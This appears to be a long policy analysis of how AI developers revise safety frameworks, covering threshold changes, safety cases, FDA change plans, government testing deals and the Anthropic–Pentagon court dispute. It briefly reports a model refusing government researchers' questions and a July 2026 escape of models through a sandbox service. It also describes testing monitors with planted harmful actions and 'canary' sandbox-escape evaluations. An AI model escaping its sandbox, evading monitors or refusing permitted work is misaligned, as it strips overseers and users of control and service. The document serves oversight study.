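A company may change a threshold because it has learned that the old one was in the wrong place, or because it wants to avoid the consequences of crossing it. The timing of the change and the reason the company gives are some evidence of which is true. A reason about risk, such as evidence that a capability is less dangerous than people thought, supports moving the threshold. If the company objects to the burden of complying, that supports changing what it must do after crossing the threshold, but it isn't evidence that the threshold was wrong.

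An earlier revision by Anthropic gave the first kind of reason, one about the danger. In October 2024, the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a prompt for more testing. Anthropic had concluded that the capability, at the level it first chose, did not warrant those safeguards, though that conclusion can be disputed.

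The April and July changes also look mostly like learning. Anthropic explained what it wanted to detect and why the wording failed to capture it. Both times it chose the reading that is harder to satisfy, which is a reason for suspicion. But the trigger fired four months after the second change, based on expected progress, before the company had observed the doubling in its current models.

The February rewrite is harder to defend. Anthropic had just found it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold, and the rewrite removed that threshold and made the consequences of crossing the remaining one milder. The company's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. That argument concerns the consequences, so Anthropic could have accepted it and still kept a threshold for entry-level research.

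Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and finds it particularly weak on automated research. A defence of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that such documents can be useful without being ironclad, because they spread good practice, influence regulation and build a common understanding of the risks. The November declaration partly supports both views. It gave investors and the public important information they might not otherwise have had, but did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training.

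A developer could make its motives easier to judge by continuing to report results against the old wording for a while after adopting new wording. Anthropic published a verdict on Opus 4.6 under the old threshold before it changed the policy. If it had also published verdicts under that threshold for its next few models, readers would know whether the change had let it avoid declaring that a model had crossed the old threshold.

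### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI decided to revise its Preparedness Framework because of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and the finding in August that Astra might have reached Critical. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework that would bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect the environments in which models operate. According to Axios, OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

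As far as the public record shows, OpenAI had not published the new version by early December, so nobody outside the company can tell what it will change. OpenAI released Astra in September under the version dated April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels. That release was OpenAI's first public release of a model rated High for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company uses in research, internal deployment and public release. It explains current practice but doesn't replace the framework.

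OpenAI had already changed its practice a good deal. Before the breach, it concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It now monitors all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

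Fixing the safeguards before rewriting the rules makes sense, since a framework drafted within days of an incident might cover little beyond that incident. But the rewrite is already later than OpenAI planned, and the company has since released models rated Critical in one category and High in another. Until the new version appears, its strictest requirements exist only in announcements. A trigger for revision should therefore come with a deadline for finishing the revision, or at least for publishing the interim rules in one place.

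### Which triggers fire for the overnight agent

The table applies the main kinds of rule to the planned change from coding assistant to overnight agent.

| Trigger | Rule | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Assess the framework every twelve months | Perhaps not until months after launch |
| Measured capability | Retest after a fourfold rise in effective compute | No, because the model is the same |
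| Measured capability | Analyse any significantly more capable release | No, for the same reason |
| Change of use | Reassess before a material change in tools or oversight | Yes, before launch |
| Incident | Review after a serious incident or near miss | Only after something has gone wrong, unless other developers' incidents count |

New equipment might push the model over a capability threshold, particularly if the original tests didn't include internet access. But neither capability rule in the table would require the developer to repeat those tests. The 2026 testing incidents could already have set off an incident trigger that covers similar models, since they too involved agents with unexpected or poorly controlled internet access.

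The change of use is therefore the only dependable trigger before launch, but people dispute what counts as "material". The developer can reduce such disputes by naming changes that anyone can check. Its rule might require a review whenever a product stops requiring a person to confirm each step, gains access to the internet or starts keeping notes between sessions. The overnight agent meets all three conditions, so a product manager could not avoid a review by calling the change minor.

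Growth in use needs a numerical threshold for review, because it may happen without anyone deciding on it. The developer could require a review before the agent takes more unattended steps in a night than its tests covered. The original test covered 3,000 steps. At 200 steps each, 15 customers would reach that limit on the first night, so the developer would know before launch that it needed a larger test.

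## Retesting the system and approving the revised standard

Once a trigger fires for the overnight agent, its developer has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to sell, and whether to replace the sentence "a human oversees every action that the system takes" with a rule about automated monitoring. The first decision depends on test results and covers only that agent, while the second depends on what the old wording protected and covers every product the company launches afterwards.

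Approving the agent and approving the revised standard are easy to confuse because the same people often make both decisions. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group advises on both. If a company approves the agent but doesn't revise the standard, it is making an exception to its own rule.

The developer should write the revised standard before retesting the system. Suppose the agent's monitor catches 80 percent of the harmful actions that testers plant. A developer that already knows this figure will be tempted to set the required rate at 80 percent or lower. If it set the rate before the test, it has to accept the result or improve the monitor.

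### How much to test again

The easiest option is to reuse the old evidence and explain in writing why it still applies. OpenAI expects to do this often because many safeguards work in several products. It also ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a compressed or further-trained version of a model it has found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Reuse is reasonable when the developer identifies what the old result depended on and shows that this has not changed.

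The next option is to run extra tests on whatever changed. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or believes a model's risks may have materially changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. Because changes can interact, at least one test should cover the complete new configuration.

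A developer needs to retest the whole system from the beginning when it cannot tell what a change has affected. At OpenAI, this means running automated capability tests and reporting the results. If the model has reached a threshold, a second report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for deeper studies, such as attacks by human experts.

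It can choose a different option for each piece of evidence, but only if it knows which conclusions depend on which evidence.

### Safety cases and their upkeep

A safety case records those dependencies. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers now use them too.

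A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones and explains why the evidence supports each. For the original coding assistant, the main claim might be that it will not seriously damage a customer's systems. A smaller claim might be that harmful commands do not run, because a programmer sees each command first. The evidence could be a study in which programmers rejected nearly all the harmful commands researchers planted.

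The explanation of how evidence supports a claim matters as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for advanced AI that places evidence beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect them. In the assistant's case, a later reviewer can tell from the words "because a programmer sees each one first" when the study stops being relevant.

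Feakins and colleagues' broader complaint is that research on safety cases for advanced AI has concentrated on the decision to deploy, while engineers in older industries maintain a case from the start of design until they retire the system. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They warn against "paper safety", in which a company writes the case to confirm a decision it has already made. They also discuss Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for AI, who thinks that the format encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly maintained case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

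Upkeep matters more for AI than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An engineer can calculate much of a wing's strength from its design, but nobody can yet calculate how a language model will behave from its developers' training decisions. The safety argument for a model therefore has to rely more on test results, which are the part a change of context is most likely to invalidate.

Two companies already do some of this work. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it records the foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its justification. Anthropic commits either to keep using the safeguards described in its risk reports or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Those reports appear every three to six months, so a reader could be relying on an outdated description for up to six months.

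A developer could shorten the delay by assigning each claim a live measurement and a person responsible for it. For the coding assistant, the measurement could be the share of commands that a programmer confirms. If that share fell below, say, 99 percent, the claim about confirmation would lapse, and so would the product's approval, until somebody repaired the argument.

### Retesting the overnight agent

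The table sorts the assistant's old evidence by whether it still supports a claim about the agent.

| Evidence for the assistant | Does it survive? | New test for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights are secure | Yes, if the developer stores them in the same place | None |
| The model lacks certain dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the tests included internet access and long unattended runs | Otherwise, repeat them with the agent's tools |
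| The model refuses harmful requests in chat | No, because tools can change what a model refuses | Send the same requests to the agent |
| Programmers reject bad commands | No, because nobody confirms them | Plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor blocks |
| Restricted permissions limit the damage | No, because the permissions are wider | Attack the agent's sandbox |
| 3,000 steps without a failure | Only as evidence about the assistant | Run whole nights of realistic work, with notes from earlier sessions |

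OpenAI's framework suggests ways to run several of these tests. To test a monitor, experts can train an agent to misbehave, or act as a misbehaving agent themselves, and measure how much of the harmful behaviour the monitor detects. The developer also has to test what happens after the monitor raises an alert. In OpenAI's examples, an alert counts as a safeguard if the system blocks the action, or if studies show that people with the relevant expertise understand such alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs. A customer who is asleep at 3 a.m. can't act on an alert, so the agent's monitor must block actions itself or the developer must employ a night shift.

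For the sandbox, OpenAI suggests "canary evaluations", in which the model tries to get past a simpler, deliberately weaker version of the real controls. If the model fails, the developer has some margin of safety. A success warns the developer before the model can defeat the real controls. The attack should also cover every service the sandbox relies on, since OpenAI's models escaped through one of these services in July 2026.

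Developers can defend some systems by showing that the model can't carry out tasks alone, but that argument no longer works for this agent, because customers will buy it because it can work alone.

The developer can let some customers use the agent before all the test results are in. When OpenAI's advisory group finds safeguards insufficient, it can recommend different deployment conditions instead of rejecting the launch. For the first month, the developer might accept only ten customers it knows well, which would keep the agent below 3,000 unattended steps a night. The agent would work on a sealed copy of each project, visit only approved websites and keep no notes between sessions. A person would confirm any action that deletes data or publishes code.

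Each of these limits is there because the developer doesn't yet have certain evidence, so the approval should state which result would justify lifting it. The ban on notes, for example, could end once the agent has passed the overnight tests with notes from earlier sessions loaded. The approval should also expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Otherwise the trial could continue indefinitely, even after the developer stopped collecting evidence.

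### Approving changes in advance

The agent will keep changing after launch, as customers ask for more websites and longer runs. If every request means another round of approval, product teams will have a strong incentive to call changes minor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a procedure for approving some changes before they happen. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains it, and the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part plan. The procedure has five steps:

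1. The maker describes each planned change to the device. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. For each change, the maker sets out the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the result must pass and how it will release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests will control the risks.
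4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If problems with the plan remain, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA can authorise the device alone.
5. When the maker later wants to make a planned change, it follows the agreed method. If the change passes, the maker documents it and releases it without a new application.

The maker will probably need a new application for a significant change outside the plan, or for a planned change that it tests by a different method. Changes to the plan itself generally need one too. Departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of US law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

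The guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions from photographs. The software's plan covers new smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, so the maker can add two more phones after the agreed tests. The maker cannot add a heat-sensing camera, because the plan does not mention one. It also cannot release a version for patients to use themselves, because that introduces risks nobody considered when the FDA approved the plan. Turning a coding assistant into an overnight agent is similar to releasing the patient version, because both remove the trained person who used to check the output.

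Makers are using the procedure for real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on data from patients whose records the maker had not used for training. The maker also checked that the update performed no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. EU law makes a similar exception for changes defined in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

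### What general-purpose AI would need

The skin software has one use, a known kind of input and a measurable pass mark, but a general-purpose model has none of these until somebody builds a product around it. A plan for the model alone could therefore specify little.

Even in medicine, makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict a crisis before it begins. The maker needs a new application before it can advertise this ability. Unexpected abilities are normal in general-purpose models, and users can find and exploit them whether or not the developer advertises them.

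One way round this is to freeze the model and plan changes only to the software around it, called the harness. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface (2026)* proposes such a design for AI agents in lending. The operator allows only a set list of edits to the harness, with a set rule for accepting them, and can therefore describe every permitted version before deployment. However, the paper's simulation contained no language model, so it doesn't show how a real one would behave as its harness changed.

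A company can freeze a model only if it controls which version it runs. Many product makers use a model from another developer, who may update it. In 2026, the FDA asked for comments on this and related problems in its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering options ranging from having the maker keep records to requiring FDA authorisation before each change.

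If the model does change, the developer has to show that it changed only where it was supposed to. Usama and Qadir (2026) devised a test for this in *Where Did the Update Go?*. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can alter it later. The developer then runs the old and new models on the same traffic and counts how often their decisions differ on inputs the update should not affect, which can be done without knowing the correct answers.

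Limiting the total rate of change would not work, because the total includes changes inside the boundary. If a share m of the traffic lies inside, the total rate is m × (rate inside) + (1 − m) × (rate outside). In one update, 8.9 percent of the traffic was inside and 23.7 percent of the model's decisions there changed. Those changes alone amount to 2.1 percent of all decisions, so the update would exceed a 2 percent limit even if nothing outside the boundary had changed.

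When Usama and Qadir gave models narrow updates by a common low-cost method, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared boundary. Average accuracy concealed the changes outside it. A medical update to one model raised its accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 percentage points, but 4.4 percent of its answers to those questions went from wrong to right, 3.3 percent from right to wrong, and 2.2 percent from one wrong answer to another. A developer that reused its old non-medical test results after this update would have been wrong about roughly one answer in ten.

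The new model can be trained to match the old one's decisions on a broad sample of prompts. With this training, many updates could pass a test that allowed 5 percent of decisions outside the boundary to change, using a few hundred to a few thousand samples. This worked for multiple-choice questions, but no update passed in open-ended chat, where processing the same inputs in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of responses even when the model was unchanged.

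An agent's overnight software work is much closer to open-ended chat than to a multiple-choice test. A 5 percent allowance is far too loose for a developer worried about one disastrous command in 100,000. The test also counts both improvements and deteriorations, so the developer would still need separate tests for harm.

AI systems may have to do much of the grading, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI (2026)* points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating AI judges. A plan for the overnight agent would need pass marks for its monitor and its graders as well as for the agent.

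The FDA is also considering checks after release, including regular benchmark tests and clinician reviews of samples, which could catch unplanned changes. But FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* observes that the agency has in practice been reluctant to let later data make up for uncertainty at the time of approval. That reluctance seems right for an AI agent that can do irreversible damage in one night.

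Finally, somebody must be able to reject the plan. *Update Opacity (2026)* suggests that companies could voluntarily adopt the EU's general approach to system changes, in which a substantial change renews the provider's duties. Companies could easily copy the procedure, but one that writes, approves and enforces its own plan lacks the FDA's reason to reject it. An auditor who can withhold a certificate, or a customer with a contract, could provide some of that pressure.

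Under these conditions, the agent's developer could freeze the model, then get advance approval to add websites of a specified kind or extend a night's work from 200 steps to 300. Each change would have its own tests and pass marks. A new model or access to a customer's live systems should still require a fresh decision.

### Who may amend a company's framework

Tests can show whether an agent's monitor works, but they can't determine how much monitoring the company should require. The standard's main protection is that someone who doesn't benefit from weakening it must approve any revision. Companies differ in how much of this protection they provide.

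At Anthropic, the board's approval is a real check because changes proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't take effect without it. The board also consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The Responsible Scaling Officer is less independent, because this staff member also approves deployment decisions and interprets the policy. An officer who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore propose replacing it.

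The Trust has more power over some decisions about systems than over the policy's text. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, and the Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report. A decision to go ahead also needs approval from both the Trust and the board if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. But Anthropic only has to consult the Trust to amend the policy. This is odd, because an amendment can remove the rule that would have made a decision difficult.

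At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a designated deputy decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board may reverse a decision. If OpenAI's board does nothing, an amendment stands, while at Anthropic it fails. This difference would matter most when directors are busy or poorly informed.

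OpenAI uses another procedure for the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law. Several senior officers may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process and decides which are necessary. OpenAI presents material updates to two boards "for oversight", but the procedure does not mention a vote. Lawyers are better placed to judge whether a text satisfies a statute than whether automated monitoring can replace a programmer.

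At G42, a governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them, so a second body reviews each change. But both bodies belong to the company, and executives usually have commercial targets to meet.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is harder to assess. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in twelve companies' frameworks and found one described in detail only at Anthropic, with related roles at G42, Cohere and Microsoft. Naming an officer would let outsiders know whom to hold responsible for an amendment, though it would not make the amendment independent.

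Because no outsider has a veto, internal checks matter more, but they are often weak. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers examine whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. For example, they could confirm that the board voted on an amendment without considering whether the amendment was wise.

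Even a board that must approve each change may agree to weaken a rule. Anthropic already had its current amendment procedure when it removed the threshold for entry-level AI research in February 2026. The directors may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't tell from the approval alone whether they tested management's argument or simply accepted it.

The developer of the overnight agent could better inform its board by submitting two documents with the new sentence on automated monitoring. The first would be a list of every other product that would no longer need a person's confirmation, and the second would be a case against the change, written by someone outside the product team. The directors might then approve automated monitoring only for agents that work in a sandbox and keep the old sentence for everything else.

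## Renegotiating with a government as tester or customer

A company needs only its board's approval to change its own framework, but a government that has signed an agreement may want something in return for changing it. In 2026, the US government renegotiated its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. As a customer, it also asked Anthropic to drop limits on military use, and the dispute went to court.

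### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 were memoranda of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. The arrangement lasted because the government got to see models before the public did and the companies got expert testers. In September 2025, NIST (2025), the institute's parent body, reported that the testing had led both companies to make concrete security improvements.

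On 5 May 2026, the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic now had "updated MOUs".

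The table compares the May announcement with the original one, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Purpose | To study capabilities and safety risks, and ways to reduce those risks | To assess capabilities and national security risks, and to follow international competition in AI |
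| Evaluators | The institute, which planned to give feedback with its UK counterpart | The centre, with evaluators from across government |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Later changes | Not mentioned | Terms flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI |

Testing after release was not new. The clearest changes are the emphasis on national security and the support for classified testing, but even these may be smaller in practice than on paper. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre's core work stayed largely the same, as it still tested models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

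The flexible drafting could matter more than either change. If the developer of the overnight agent had such an agreement, the centre could probably test the agent with internet access and memory without amending the text, which would save months. The flexibility would also make it easier for the two parties to reinterpret the terms in private.

Outsiders already know little about the terms, because the May announcement included neither the old ones nor the new ones. It didn't specify whether a company must submit every major model, who may publish the results, or whether a bad result delays a release. Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, citing Reuters, reports that the department gave no explanation and points out that the removal didn't necessarily mean the testing had ended.

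### What happened to the testing centre

A testing agreement can also go out of date because the tester changes. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST became acting director.

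Events in June also showed how little authority the centre had. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, formally took the decision. The centre had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations seemed to have had little influence. Nobody in the federal government or the companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

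The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

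Anthropic's promise about future releases went further than anything the government had announced about the testing agreements. The company made this promise while two of its most advanced products were off the market or restricted to selected customers. The government may have had good security reasons for the order, but the order also greatly improved the government's bargaining position.

The government was building another testing scheme at the same time. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but didn't disclose its contents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Five Democratic senators complained that month of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models.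 *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret in October.

In late September, around the time of the White House safety accord, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre, renamed again, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

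In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

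Both could happen. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether its findings have become softer, and a company that says the government tested its model offers weaker reassurance than it did in 2025, even if the text of the agreement hasn't changed.

### How the Pentagon talks failed

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a $200 million contract that the company signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military later used Claude in classified systems. This reportedly included the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

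That winter, the two sides negotiated over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values.

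The Pentagon worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, also argued that a supplier to the military can't exclude military work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two limits most accounts attribute to the company, and a ban on all weapons development would affect most defence contractors.

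The underlying disagreement was about who may change the agreement's scope when military needs change. Under an "all lawful purposes" clause, the permitted uses can expand whenever Congress changes the law or government lawyers reinterpret it, and the company has no say. If the agreement instead lists banned uses, the military needs the company's consent for anything on the list, even when the need is urgent. Each side could reasonably object to giving the other that power.

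Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The company refused, the same week it replaced its safety framework. Trump and Hegseth then gave the government six months to stop using Anthropic's tools.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The declaration meant defence contractors could also have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, notes that the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

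That same spring, one part of the government was excluding Anthropic while another was renewing an agreement to test its models. Michael himself said in May that Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws, was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, one for each law. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated the company's right to free speech. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

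On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The outcomes differed partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, at issue in Washington, covers the risk that "any person" will do so, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive, but held that this law didn't require one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought it did.

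The majority relied mainly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that something similar could happen in combat.

This evidence has weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, almost any AI developer could pose a supply chain risk, since every developer shapes what its model will refuse.

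The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, despite having the same facts and record. Lin saw the designation as punishment for speaking out. The Washington majority decided that the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy and followed from the company's refusal of one contract term. The second finding may worry other suppliers more, because a company can avoid criticizing the Pentagon publicly but can't negotiate without sometimes refusing a term.

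On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also objects that Hegseth didn't give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had accepted that the Pentagon didn't follow the procedure, but called the error harmless.

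On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the D.C. Circuit to grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

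For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the latter as an active requirement. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or in its supply chain, but he did not rule out other uses.

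### OpenAI's military terms

OpenAI works for the Pentagon under limits that sound much like those Anthropic wanted. In principles published in July 2026, it said that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's view that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone".

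If the Pentagon can accept these limits from OpenAI, what Anthropic's limits cover can't fully explain why its talks failed. The two companies' limits may work differently. A ban can refer to existing law or go beyond it, and either the military or the supplier may decide whether an operation breaches it. The Washington court's evidence concerned a model that refused and a company that objected to an operation, which suggests that the Pentagon cared a great deal about who applies the limit. Personal and political hostility may also have contributed, as the removal of Burns suggests. OpenAI's summary of its contracts is too short to show which explanation is right.

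### The hold-up problem

A supplier often has to spend money on a particular customer before it gets paid. Once it has done so, the customer can press for new terms, because the supplier can't recover the money and what it has built may be worth little to anyone else. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a defence ministry wants the overnight coding agent on its closed network. Adapting the agent would cost the developer $6 million. The adapted agent would be worth $10 million to the ministry but only $1 million to any other customer. The two sides agree on a price of $8 million, so each gains $2 million.

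After the developer has spent its $6 million, the ministry reopens the price. If the talks fail, the developer can get $1 million elsewhere and the ministry gets nothing. An agreement is therefore worth $9 million more to the two sides combined than a failure. If they split that gain equally, the developer receives 1 + 9/2 = $5.5 million, which is less than it spent. A developer that expects this will refuse to adapt the agent, and both sides will lose a profitable deal.

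The ministry could instead leave the price alone and ask the developer to remove a safeguard, such as the monitor that blocks harmful actions. If removing it would cost the developer $5 million in damage to its reputation and other products, the developer would have rejected this demand before it started work, since the deal offered only $2 million of profit. Now, before counting that damage, it would get $8 million for agreeing and $1 million for walking away. It would accept any harm below $7 million, so it removes the monitor. The developer agrees now because it has spent money that it can't get back, not because the agent or the developer's opinion of the safeguard has changed.

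A detailed contract helps, but nobody can list every future use of a general-purpose system. The customer may also be sincere when it says its needs have changed, so a court may struggle to tell hold-up from honest adaptation.

Customers can suffer hold-up too. Once the ministry's staff rely on the agent, the developer could threaten to withdraw it unless the ministry accepts new restrictions. The Pentagon's fear of a refusal in the middle of an operation was similar. It had allowed Claude into classified systems, and a six-month phase-out suggests that replacing it would take time. Anthropic, for its part, had built a government version of Claude and risked losing military contractors as customers, as well as the Pentagon.

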